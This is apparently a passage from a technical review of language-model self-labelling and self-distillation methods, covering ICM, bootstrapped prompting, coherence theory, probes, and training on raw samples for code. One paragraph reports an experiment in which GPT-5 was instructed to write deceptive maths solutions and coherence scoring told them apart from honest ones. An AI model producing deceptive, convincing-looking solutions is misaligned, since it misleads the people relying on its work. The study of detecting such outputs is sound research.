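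Part of the gap in the original ICM experiments came from a formatting error. Their prompts ended with a space, but Llama's word tokens usually include the preceding space. Ordinary words therefore rarely follow a separate space, so a base model given a trailing space predicts a number instead. Given "The capital of France is" with an extra space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres. When Shrivastava and colleagues removed the space, zero-shot accuracy rose slightly and accuracy with random labels rose more.

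Random labels aren't always enough. On the blog posts, they lowered accuracy well below the zero-shot level of about 75%, which gives a negative share of the gap. Golden labels reached only about 78% there, and one round of bootstrapping matched them. On GSM8K, random labels raised accuracy, but it levelled off near 61%, while accuracy with golden labels kept rising to about 68% with more examples. Correct labels therefore matter on this task, and bootstrapping is meant to produce them.

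### The bootstrapping procedure

The main version of the procedure has two rounds:

1. Draw a random subset of the training items and label them with no examples in the prompt.
2. Draw eight of these items for each prompt, four labelled True and four labelled False. Use them as examples to label a new random subset.
3. Draw 128 of the new labels, again half True and half False, and put them in the prompt when answering the test questions.

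For fine-tuning, the last step uses 32 examples to label 512 training items. The model trains on those labels, then labels the next 512 items, and repeats this for three passes through the training data.

The program picks whichever of "True" and "False" has the higher probability, so sampling temperature has no effect. The only randomness is in which items the program draws.

On GSM8K, accuracy hardly improved over random labels until the second round. A likely reason is that the zero-shot labels are barely better than guesses, so examples with these labels work much like randomly labelled ones. These examples still make the task clear enough to raise accuracy, so the second round starts from better labels. On TruthfulQA, both rounds helped. On Alpaca, random labels had already closed nearly all of the gap.

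Running more rounds, or using more examples in the last round, added at most one or two points to few-shot accuracy and nothing to accuracy after fine-tuning. Gwern's prediction that the trick works only once was slightly too strict but mostly right. Liu and colleagues' maths prompts also stopped improving after about two rounds. Starting from random labels rather than zero-shot predictions made little difference to the final result.

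Shrivastava and colleagues also tried keeping only the 64 most confident True labels and the 64 most confident False labels from each set of 512. After one round, this helped on TruthfulQA, where the most confident quarter of the labels was much more accurate than average. On GSM8K and Alpaca, the most confident quarter was only slightly more accurate, and the selection made little difference. After more rounds, the selection was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping on any of the three datasets.

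### What the consistency rule adds

The simple methods apply consistency directly instead of searching for the best set of labels. For each maths problem, the program finds the candidate solution for which the model scores "True" highest relative to "False". If "True" scores higher than "False" for that solution, the program labels it True, along with any others that reach the same number, and labels the rest False. Otherwise, it labels them all False.

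Making the labels consistent can help a great deal when the model favours one label. Suppose a model comparing two replies gives "A is better than B" a 90% chance of being true and "B is better than A" a 70% chance. Judged separately, both claims are labelled True, so one label must be wrong. The consistency rule keeps the label with the higher probability and reverses the other. If A really is better, both labels are now correct, and the model had already ranked the replies correctly even though its bias towards "True" gave both claims the same label.

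Without any bootstrapping, fine-tuning on zero-shot labels corrected in this way nearly matched fine-tuning on golden labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA. The rule relies on knowledge from outside the model, because someone has to know which claims contradict each other. It is weaker than an external check because it doesn't show which of two contradictory claims is true, but it rules out many wrong combinations. It also needs several candidate answers to each question, and a user may have just one to assess, so Shrivastava and colleagues applied it only to the training items when they compared methods.

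### Why labels that fit together might be true

Two rounds of bootstrapping reach about the same accuracy as ICM without optimising mutual predictability directly. They may still increase it indirectly, because each new label depends on the earlier labels in the prompt. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, turn this into a theory. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set, with each answer conditioned on those before it:

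coherence = Σₙ log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

The paper's example about sauces shows most clearly how answering questions together differs from answering each one separately. Thirty percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other seventy percent are split among four combinations without mayonnaise, at 17.5% each. Asked about burgers alone, a model should choose mustard, at 35%, over mayonnaise, at 30%. Asked about burgers and fries together, it should choose mayonnaise for both, because that is the most probable pair of answers.

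Bootstrapping approximates a search for such combinations. If the order of the examples doesn't matter, a model that answers the questions in turn at a sampling temperature of 1, with all its earlier answers in the prompt, samples from its joint distribution over answers. Lower temperatures should favour more coherent sets, but the approximation gets worse as the temperature moves away from 1. Because each answer is fixed before the later ones exist, bootstrapping can miss the most coherent set, much as greedy decoding can miss the most probable sentence by fixing the first word too early. ICM and Qiu and colleagues' method avoid this by revising earlier answers.

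Coherent answers can be false, so the theory also needs a reason to expect them to be true. Qiu and colleagues find that reason in pretraining. They prove that, among methods that favour compressible sets of answers, the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy comes from using the model closest to the process that generated the true answers. In practice, the closest available model is a pretrained one. They acknowledge that this choice maximises a lower bound on accuracy, and that the proof does not show that the method beats its alternatives on ordinary tasks.

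In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to maths problems and, under instruction, deceptive ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when scoring them individually. But honest solutions to related problems made each other more predictable than deceptive ones did, and this difference separated the two kinds. A solution written to look convincing on its own apparently fits less well with others on the same topic. The experiment doesn't show whether this also holds for errors a model makes without being told to deceive.

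The researchers then tested the method on free-form answers to GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each round, the model kept about a quarter of its current answers to 100 questions as examples and answered the other questions again. Average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6% in 40 rounds. On 200 questions outside this set, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%. In early trials, some runs collapsed onto a narrow set of answers, so the researchers had the model answer with the original prompt half the time.

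The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round takes golden labels, and choosing the maximum of 40 noisy measurements exaggerates the gain. The paper places the peak near round 20, which is the average across runs. That average has a standard error of 1.6 rounds over 100 runs, which implies a standard deviation of 16 rounds, more than if the peaks were spread evenly across the 40 rounds. Many runs must have peaked near the beginning or the end, so stopping at round 20 would be unreliable. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model on GSM8K with its own prompt. The two evaluations differ, but much of the improvement may come from making up for a weak starting prompt.

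### More training data

The fine-tuning experiments used roughly 2,000 labelled items. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 30,000. Accuracy with golden labels rose by about ten points. Most of the self-labelling methods gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data, which is close to guessing because there are two possible labels in roughly equal numbers.

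These results fit the view that self-labelling brings out what the model can already do. A small set of golden labels mostly does the same, which is why self-made labels can match it. A large set can also teach the model something new, which its own labels can't do. Wen and colleagues saw a similar difference with reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, most reward models scored close to chance, but one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

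More unlabelled data can still help at a smaller scale. The Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on ICM labels improved from 74% to 79% average accuracy when its training set grew from 512 to 5,000 pairs. Wen and colleagues expected larger sets to bring further gains. The 30,000-item experiments make that less likely, though Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at that size.

The collapse probably comes from having the model produce new labels while it trains. Any systematic error in the labels for one batch shifts the model slightly, and the shifted model then labels the next batch. With batches of 512, the model goes through this loop 12 times in three passes over 2,048 items, and about 59 times in a single pass over 30,000 items. The larger experiment therefore increases the number of rounds as well as the amount of data.

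Freezing all the labels before training prevented the collapse. The frozen labels still contain errors, but the model can't add new errors to its training data as it changes. On small training sets, however, frozen zero-shot labels with the consistency rule did significantly worse than labels updated during training. Updating seems to help for the first dozen or so rounds, while the model is improving, but to do harm if it continues too long. Even with frozen labels, methods that used random examples or bootstrapping gained nothing from the larger training set.

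### Doubts about the original results

Shrivastava and colleagues also could not reproduce ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and slowly fell to 60%. The ICM researchers confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other people told Shrivastava and colleagues that they had run into similar problems. Stopping the search when accuracy peaks would not be a fair solution, because finding the peak requires golden labels.

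Some evidence does support ICM. Wen and colleagues were at first sceptical of their own results, and one of them reproduced the findings on the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model with separate code. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgements on three datasets with four models, and report that it outperformed every base model and chatbot they tested. The failed attempts therefore mainly cast doubt on the stability of the search. The simpler methods also show that base models' labels for these datasets are nearly as good as golden labels, so the failures don't undermine that finding.

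The search is also slow. To consider one label, ICM has to score all the labels it has accepted so far, so the total work grows with the square of the number of labels. Labelling 256 Alpaca items with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four H200 chips. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples took about 40 minutes to label 1,000 items.

A different problem affects the TruthfulQA results for both ICM and the simple methods. The ICM paper describes the rule for this dataset as "two different answers can't both be true". But according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the experiments grouped answers by their golden labels, so two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if their golden labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't.

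One question is about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the golden label False, so the rule requires them to be labelled all true or all false. A model with no information except that London is a capital can then label all four correctly. Labelling all four true would also be an obvious contradiction, which makes that labelling less predictable and pushes the search towards the correct one. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to make their results comparable. Any TruthfulQA figure that relies on consistency, including ICM's 90.9%, therefore depends partly on the golden labels. Plain bootstrapping doesn't use the rule, but its TruthfulQA accuracy still moved towards the golden level with each round.

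### Misleading features

All of these datasets suit self-labelling because the training items are split about evenly between true and false, each has a definite answer, and no other feature is more prominent than the one the researchers want. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026).

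They tested bootstrapped prompts along with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One probe, CCS (contrast-consistent search), learns without labels. It looks for a direction in the activations that gives confident, opposite scores to a claim followed by "yes" and the same claim followed by "no". Another uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these pairs differ most.

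In the test of misleading features, the model chose between a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem, and the prompt attributed one of the two, picked at random, to a professor. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. When one solution had extra punctuation instead, most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy, and when one had its tense changed, most stayed within two. The harm thus seems to depend on how strongly the model responds to the feature.

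The same thing happened with naturally occurring features. The LIAR dataset contains political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when prompted to judge whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. On a set of online comments, most methods meant to detect sexually explicit language tracked toxicity at least as closely. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception on the comments, but it failed on LIAR.

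### Unbalanced training sets

Someone looking for rare failures may have very few examples of them. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

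When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. Results were already low with a balanced set, which the researchers attribute partly to distracting features such as length. Skewed data causes a particular problem for bootstrapping if it follows the January procedure, which fills each prompt with equal numbers of True and False labels. When every training item is safe, half of the examples in the prompt must be mislabelled.

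Imbalance didn't always hurt. On GSM8K, the CCS and PCA probes did as well or better when trained only on incorrect solutions, but significantly worse when trained only on correct ones. The first result surprised Canavan and colleagues because they subtract the average activation for "yes" and for "no" before training a probe. If all the claims are false, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so the subtraction should also remove the information about truth.

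### Questions without a definite answer

A useful method should also show when the model can't answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as views on gun law. Ideally, correct solutions would get high truth scores, incorrect ones would get low scores, and opinions would fall in between.

They measured this with relative confidence, the share of the variance in all the scores that comes from differences among the maths scores:

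relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores),

where maths and politics carry equal weight in the combined set. If every opinion gets the same middling score, the result is close to 100%. If the opinions are spread exactly like the maths solutions, it is 50%. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%, including some whose AUROC on the maths problems was above 0.8. They could tell right solutions from wrong ones, but they were about as confident on the political opinions.

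The CCS probe largely learned to tell maths from politics, while bootstrapped prompting ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct (Canavan and colleagues, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, 2026). The second result is a hard case for the coherence theory. Qiu and colleagues argue that knowledge gained in pretraining makes most coherent but false sets of answers improbable. That may hold for questions of fact, but here the labels formed a coherent pattern on questions where neither answer was objectively correct.

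### Partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to combine up to 256 probes, in the hope that some would track the truth. Only combinations of PCA probes followed accuracy rather than political leaning on LIAR, but they made the corresponding error on the online comments.

The second remedy added golden labels from an easier task, statements about which of two numbers is larger. A probe trained only on those statements reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the command sequences with the 70-billion-parameter model, well above the methods that used the unbalanced data. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached with a balanced training set. Training a probe on both the easy labels and the unlabelled data sometimes helped, but no combination worked reliably on all three kinds of problem.

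The tests did not include fine-tuning, so they don't show how the full procedure of repeated labelling and training would perform under the same conditions. They may also overstate how well the unsupervised probes work. CCS and PCA find a direction but don't identify which end of it means "true", and the researchers used golden labels to choose the end that scored better. Someone without golden labels would have to choose another way, and might not notice if the choice was wrong.

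## Training on raw samples: what temperature and truncation do

Generating a program or a worked solution takes hundreds of random draws, and the sampler's settings affect each one, whereas temperature played no part in the true/false labels. The simplest way to bootstrap from programs or solutions is to fine-tune the model on its own samples without checking them. This method uses no better prompt and no filter, so any systematic change in the model has to come from the temperature and truncation.

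### Simple self-distillation

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, call this method simple self-distillation. The team, based at Apple, applied it to six open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters:

1. Sample one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, at a chosen temperature and truncation.
2. Fine-tune the model on these solutions in the ordinary way, by raising the probability of each token given the ones before it.
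3. Decode the fine-tuned model with a second set of temperature and truncation settings.

The researchers never ran the sampled programs and used no reference solutions. They discarded only empty answers and one-line stubs.

Their main test was LiveCodeBench v6, which has 131 contest problems from February to May 2025, with ten samples per problem. They also used 374 earlier problems from v5. Each pair of figures in the table gives the score before and after training. The "Thinking" models and GPT-OSS write out long reasoning before they answer.

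| Model | Training temperature | v6 pass@1 | v6 pass@5 | v5 pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 | 45.8 → 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 | 34.3 → 45.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7 → 16.2 | 23.0 → 24.0 | 12.7 → 13.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 | 67.6 → 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5 → 57.8 | 67.5 → 71.4 | 59.6 → 63.1 |
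| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1 → 68.2 | 76.7 → 80.2 | 69.1 → 69.9 |

All four Qwen models gained more on pass@5 than on pass@1. On the hard problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 18.3% to 33.6% with one sample and from 31.1% to 54.1% with five. If training had only made the model repeat its most likely answer more often, its five samples would have become more alike, and pass@5 would have gained less than pass@1.

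The smaller gains are hard to interpret for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues searched over temperatures on v6 itself, so some of the improvement there may come from settings that happen to suit those 131 problems. On v5, the gains for Llama and Qwen3-30B-Thinking shrink to 0.8 points. The researchers also decoded the models differently before and after training. They sampled from the original GPT-OSS without truncation but used a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95 for the trained version, and they sampled from the original Llama at temperature 0.9 but from the trained one at 0.7. Part of the gains for these two models may therefore come from the change in decoding settings. Finally, they trained the Qwen thinking models for only 300 steps, compared with 2,500 for the instruct models.

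Some of the smaller models got worse at other tasks. Llama's score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, fell from 4.7% to 0.3% because it often wrote a block of code instead of a final number. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on AIME and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell scripts. Some scores also rose, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained about ten points on a test of code understanding. The two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their original scores. In 2022, harsimony forecast that training without a filter would help somewhat on the trained task but hurt performance elsewhere. That forecast fits the small models better than the large ones.

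### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by a difference between two kinds of position in a program, which they call locks and forks. At a lock, only one token will work. For example, once a sorting function has defined a variable called "mid", a later line that needs it must use that name. At a fork, several tokens can each lead to a working program, as at the point where the next token determines which sorting algorithm the function will use.

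No single temperature works well at both locks, where one token is right, and forks, where several are plausible. At a lock, the model usually gives the right token a high probability, but a long tail of wrong tokens shares the rest. A low temperature suppresses this tail, but at a fork it makes the model choose the most probable token almost every time, even when another would have worked better. A high temperature restores variety at forks but also makes wrong tokens more likely at locks.

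Truncation can separate locks from forks because the number of tokens it keeps depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose the right token at a lock has probability 0.90 and ten wrong ones have 0.01 each. Three good tokens at a fork have 0.27 each, and nineteen bad ones have 0.01 each. The sampler applies temperature 2, then top-k 4, then top-p 0.75.

A temperature of 2 replaces each probability by its square root before rescaling. At the lock, this gives 0.949 for the right token and 0.1 for each wrong one. The right token's share drops to 49% because the ten wrong tokens now total 1.0. Top-k then removes seven of the wrong tokens, which raises the right token's share to 76%. This exceeds top-p's 75% threshold, so top-p discards the three remaining wrong tokens.

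At the fork, each good token's weight becomes 0.52, and the nineteen bad tokens' weights total 1.9. Top-k keeps the three good tokens, with a probability of 31% each, and one bad token, with 6%. Top-p then keeps the most likely tokens until their total reaches 75%. Two good tokens total only 63%, so it keeps all three and drops the bad one, leaving each good token with a probability of one third.

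| Sampling settings | Right token at the lock | Three good tokens at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 90% | 81% |
| Temperature 2 | 49% | 45% |
| Temperature 2, top-k 4 | 76% | 94% |
| Temperature 2, top-k 4, top-p 0.75 | 100% | 100% |

A model trained on samples from the last row would learn to strongly favor one token at the lock and to keep several tokens likely at the fork. Training on samples from the second row would make the model worse at both positions.

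The example is tidier than real text. With a top-p of 0.80 instead of 0.75, one wrong token would survive truncation at the lock and make up about 10% of the samples there. Truncation also removes improbable tokens whether or not they are wrong. If the only workable choice at a fork ranked fifth, a top-k of 4 would remove it from the training data.

### The loss in three parts

At each position, fine-tuning pulls the model towards the distribution that produced the samples. Zhang and colleagues show that the loss then splits exactly into three parts and a constant:

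loss = −log p(S) + (1 − T) · H(p_S) + T · KL(q ‖ p_S,T) + constant.

S is the set of tokens that survive truncation, T is the training temperature, and q is the distribution of the samples. The model in training assigns S a total probability of p(S). Rescaling its probabilities within S to sum to one gives p_S, and applying temperature T to p_S gives p_S,T.

The first part is zero only when the model puts all its probability on S. In the example, it starts at −log 0.90 ≈ 0.11 at the lock and −log 0.81 ≈ 0.21 at the fork. Training reduces it by taking probability away from every token in the tail. The softmax function that produces the model's probabilities never outputs exactly zero, so this pressure weakens during training but doesn't stop.

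In the second part, H is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

H(p_S) = T/(T − 1) · log Σᵢ pᵢ^(1/T), summing over the tokens in S.

The entropy of the surviving tokens is log 3 when three are equally likely and zero when only one survives. When T is above 1, the factor (1 − T) is negative, so the loss falls as the surviving tokens' probabilities become more even. When T is below 1, the factor is positive and training makes them less even. At a lock with one surviving token, this part of the loss is zero and has no effect.

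The third part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. It trains the model to rank the surviving tokens in the same order as the original model did. If two tokens survive with shares of 80% and 20%, the training target at T = 2 is 67% and 33%, which brings the shares closer together but keeps their order. As a result, training sharpens the distribution at locks and flattens it at forks.

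With a temperature of 1 and no truncation, all three parts are zero at the start, so unaltered samples bring no systematic gain. The average update is also zero because it equals Σ p · ∇log p, which is the gradient of Σ p, and Σ p is always one.

### How the two temperatures combine

The sampler applies a temperature both when generating the training data and when decoding the trained model. If the original model gives a token probability p and the trained model has learned probabilities proportional to p^(1/T_train), decoding at T_eval gives probabilities proportional to p^(1/(T_train · T_eval)), so the temperatures multiply. For example, training on samples drawn at temperature 2 and decoding at 0.6 should give the same distribution as decoding the original model at 1.2.

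Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-30B-Instruct without truncating the training samples. They trained on samples drawn at five temperatures between 0.5 and 2, then decoded from each trained model at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. Scores were similar when the product of the training and decoding temperatures was similar. A curve that depended only on this product accounted for 75% of the variance in pass@1 and peaked at a product of about 1.2.

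Truncating the training samples raised the scores and increased the best product of training and decoding temperatures. The best run in this search trained at a temperature of 2.0 with a top-k of 10 and decoded at 1.1, a product of 2.2, and scored 49.7%. No run without truncation scored as high. The search used fewer training steps than the main experiment, which reached 55.3% with a product of 1.44, so 49.7% isn't the highest score the method can reach.

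The best product also depends on the model. For the two Qwen thinking models, the researchers used training temperatures slightly above 1 and a decoding temperature of 0.7, for products of about 0.8. Long reasoning may tolerate less randomness because a bad token can derail it at more positions, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

### Training on gibberish

To test whether the method works simply because a strong model's samples are mostly decent programs, Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the samples bad. They sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2 with no truncation and kept every sample. About 62% contained no extractable code. One sample they print has 12 lines of sensible Python followed by a jumble of words in several languages.

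The model trained on this material reached 48.1% on pass@1, up from 42.4%, and 64.0% on pass@5, up from 53.5%. On hard problems, pass@5 rose by 13.8 points. These figures come from the best of 100 combinations of training length and decoding temperature, all scored on the test problems, so they are higher than one should expect from a combination chosen in advance. But 62 of the 100 combinations beat the original model, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

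The improvement depended on truncation during decoding, with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. Training on untruncated samples does not remove the tails of the token distribution, and at a decoding temperature of 1.3 the model fell below its original score.

From this, the researchers infer that correct programs in the training data may not be the main cause of the gains. The test supports that inference, although the data still contained some useful text. More than a third of the samples contained a complete code block, and others were coherent at the start. The final training loss was 11.29. If this is the usual per-token average in natural-log units, it corresponds to guessing among about 80,000 equally likely tokens. Most of the training text must have been close to random, and the model probably learned very little from it except that it was random. What the model learned about code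 would then have come from the coherent openings.

### Could better decoding do the same?

Zhang and colleagues say that no decoding configuration can replicate the benefit of training. If that benefit lies in the shape of the distribution, though, adjusting the sampler might provide it without training. As evidence for their claim, they decoded the original models at a range of temperatures. The original Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5% on pass@1, and the trained version beat its best score by 11.8 points. The lead over the best temperature was 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 2.2 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 1.1 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, tuning the temperature removed about half of the apparent gain.

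They also argue that temperature, top-k and top-p, applied once each in any order, always keep only the highest-ranked tokens and raise their probabilities to the same power. To include the fifth-ranked token, the sampler must include the four above it. Because the exponent is the same at every position, the sampler can't flatten the choices at forks while sharpening those at locks. Training, however, can change each position's probabilities separately.

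A student that copied its data perfectly would assign, at every position, the same probabilities as the original model under the training sampler settings. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, these were a temperature of 1.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8. Anyone can decode the original model with those settings without training it, so a perfect copy can do better only because decoding it applies a sampler a second time.

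In the main experiment, the second pass used a temperature of 0.9 and again a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8. For a perfect copy, this would lower the overall temperature to 1.44 and cut the tail twice. With ten equally likely tokens, the first top-p keeps eight, and the second keeps seven of those. A single top-p of 0.64 would also keep seven. In their comparison, the researchers varied the temperature but held top-k and top-p at the values recommended for each model, so they did not test a tighter cut or two passes over the original model.

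The paper's simplified simulation shows how much a second pass can achieve. It has a vocabulary of 16 tokens, and a run succeeds if it picks one of two good openings and then the right token at one fork and three locks. With a top-p of 0.80, the original distribution succeeds at most 8.3% of the time, at a temperature of 0.64. The trained distribution, built with a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.85, succeeds 13.8% of the time at a temperature of 2.09.

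The trained distribution here is calculated directly, without a neural network, so it is a perfect copy by construction. At each lock, it assigns 94.8% probability to the right token and 5.2% to a single wrong token. A decoding temperature of 2.09 lowers the right token's share to just over 80%, which is barely enough for the second top-p to eliminate the wrong one. A sampler that applied both sets of settings in turn to the original distribution would also succeed 13.8% of the time, without any training.

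Zhang and colleagues consider a related objection, that a sampler could truncate first and apply the temperature afterwards. They answer that it would still use the original model's probabilities to choose which tokens to keep, and so repeat that model's mistakes. That is true, but a trained model that matched its target perfectly would inherit the same choice of tokens, so their answer works only if the trained model differs from its target in a helpful way.

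The trained model in the gibberish experiment must have moved only part of the way towards its data. A perfect copy of the data would behave like the original model at a temperature of 1.8, with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. At the lock in the earlier example, those settings would produce a wrong token more than 40% of the time. Real locks are often sharper than that one, but a program contains many of them, so a model that behaved this way could hardly have solved 48.1% of the problems. Perhaps the trained model learned a general habit from the coherent stretches and applied it elsewhere, but nobody has shown what the habit is.

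The measurements of the trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct are less decisive. At the same decoding settings, more tokens survive truncation than in the original model, and their probabilities are more even. The researchers interpret this as more room to explore at forks. Some of the change would follow from the training and decoding temperatures multiplying, since a model trained on samples drawn at temperature 1.6 and decoded at 1 should resemble the original decoded at 1.6. However, the trained model also has a smaller tail than the original, with more of its probability on its top-ranked tokens before any decoding settings are applied.

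On the present evidence, training beats the usually recommended sampling settings by a wide margin for the two Qwen instruct models, but we don't yet know whether it beats every sampler. Testing this would take little compute: the original model could be decoded in two passes, with the same settings as the trained one.

### Weaker results from other groups

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered samples as a baseline for a method in which the model checks its solutions before training on them. On code, training on the raw samples lowered pass@1 from 45.1% to 43.0% on LiveCodeBench v5 and from 37.5% to 36.4% on v6. Pass@1 also fell on an older version used for validation.

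In maths and science, the same recipe helped on all ten benchmarks. Scores rose from 59.3% to 62.3% on the 2026 AIME and from 50.8% to 56.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. So the experiment contradicts any general claim that training on raw samples improves code, but it doesn't show that raw samples are useless.

The sampling settings are one likely reason for the difference. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with a top-p of 0.95. A training temperature below 1 makes the probabilities of the surviving tokens less even, which reduces variety at forks, and the loose top-p leaves more of the tail at locks. Zhang and colleagues' account implies that this is a poor choice for code. But their own Llama run also used 0.8 and still gained 3.5 points, though with a tighter top-p and a different decoder before and after.

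Other differences could matter as much. Lee and Liang used a learning rate four times as high, and their code questions included puzzles where the goal is to write the shortest possible program. They also discarded samples with unfinished reasoning or no final answer. This filter doesn't check correctness, but it is a form of selection, and it may have taught the model to finish within the length limit. It could explain some of the gains in maths and science, where the model must reach a final answer, but it didn't prevent poor results on code.

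Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) also tried raw samples with coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit real software projects. In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, they collected two attempts by Qwen3.5-4B at each of 767 repair tasks and trained the model on every attempt, including the failures. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks, rose from 44.2% to 47.0%.

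This version used a temperature of 1 and no truncation, the one setting at which the theory predicts no systematic improvement. The gain was 14 tasks out of 500. It may be partly chance or come from something the theory leaves out, such as repeated training on a small, fixed set of attempts. In the same comparison, reinforcement learning with test results as the reward reached 48.0%, training the model only on its written explanations of past attempts reached 49.2%, and training on revised attempts that passed the tests reached 46.8%. One percentage point is five tasks, so the order of these methods is uncertain.

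The table sets the three groups' results side by side.

| Study | Model | Task | Sampling for training | Change in pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Contest programming | T = 1.6, top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | +12.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Contest programming | T = 1.6, top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | +7.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Contest programming | T = 1.1, top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | +3.3 |
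| Lee and Liang | Qwen3-4B | Contest programming | T = 0.8, top-p 0.95 | −2.1 (v5), −1.1 (v6) |
| Lee and Liang | Qwen3-4B | Competition maths | T = 0.8, top-p 0.95 | +3.0 (AIME), +1.7 (HMMT) |
| Light and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Software repair | T = 1.0, no truncation | +2.8 |

On contest programming, the gains increase with the training temperature, as the fork-and-lock account predicts. But both runs at 1.6 used Qwen instruct models, so the larger gains could come from the temperature, the model, or both. Those models may have had more to gain because their developers' earlier training left little variety in their outputs. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored only seven points higher with five samples than with one, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored thirteen points higher. Repeating Lee and Liang's experiment at a temperature of 1.6 with a top-p of 0.8 would test the explanation directly.

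### A different method with a similar name

Many papers from 2026 use "self-distillation" for a procedure that brings in outside information. The same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes something extra, such as the correct answer or feedback from running the code, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions without seeing that information. Results from this procedure, whether good or bad, are therefore not evidence about training on raw samples.

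Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two such methods in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, testing models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on code, science, tool use and maths. The reported gains did not carry over consistently to new problems. The researchers attribute these gains largely to overfitting and to the transfer of reasoning behaviour the model already had, and only slightly to the extra information.

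*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that the decoding temperature can determine whether training appears to help, a problem that also applies to raw self-distillation. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.4 points higher than the original model when both were decoded at 0.6, but 1.5 points lower when both were decoded at 1.0. Decoding the original model at 1.0 instead of 0.6 raised its score from 34.0% to 38.1%, about three times the 1.4-point gain from training.

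## Filtering own answers before training on them

A model trained on its unfiltered answers learns the wrong ones along with the right ones. Filtering is meant to prevent this. The model generates several answers to each question, the model itself or an external check judges them, and only the accepted ones are used for training.

Three numbers determine how much a filter can help. Let a be the share of the model's answers that are correct, r the share of correct answers the filter keeps, and w the share of wrong answers it keeps. The filter's precision is the share of kept answers that are correct:

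precision = a·r / (a·r + (1 − a)·w).

If half of the answers are correct, a filter that keeps 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones has a precision of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. A model that learned to reproduce the kept answers exactly would then be right 75% of the time. If a filter keeps the same fraction of correct and wrong answers, the kept answers are no more accurate than the full set, however strict the filter is.

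### Known answers and majority votes

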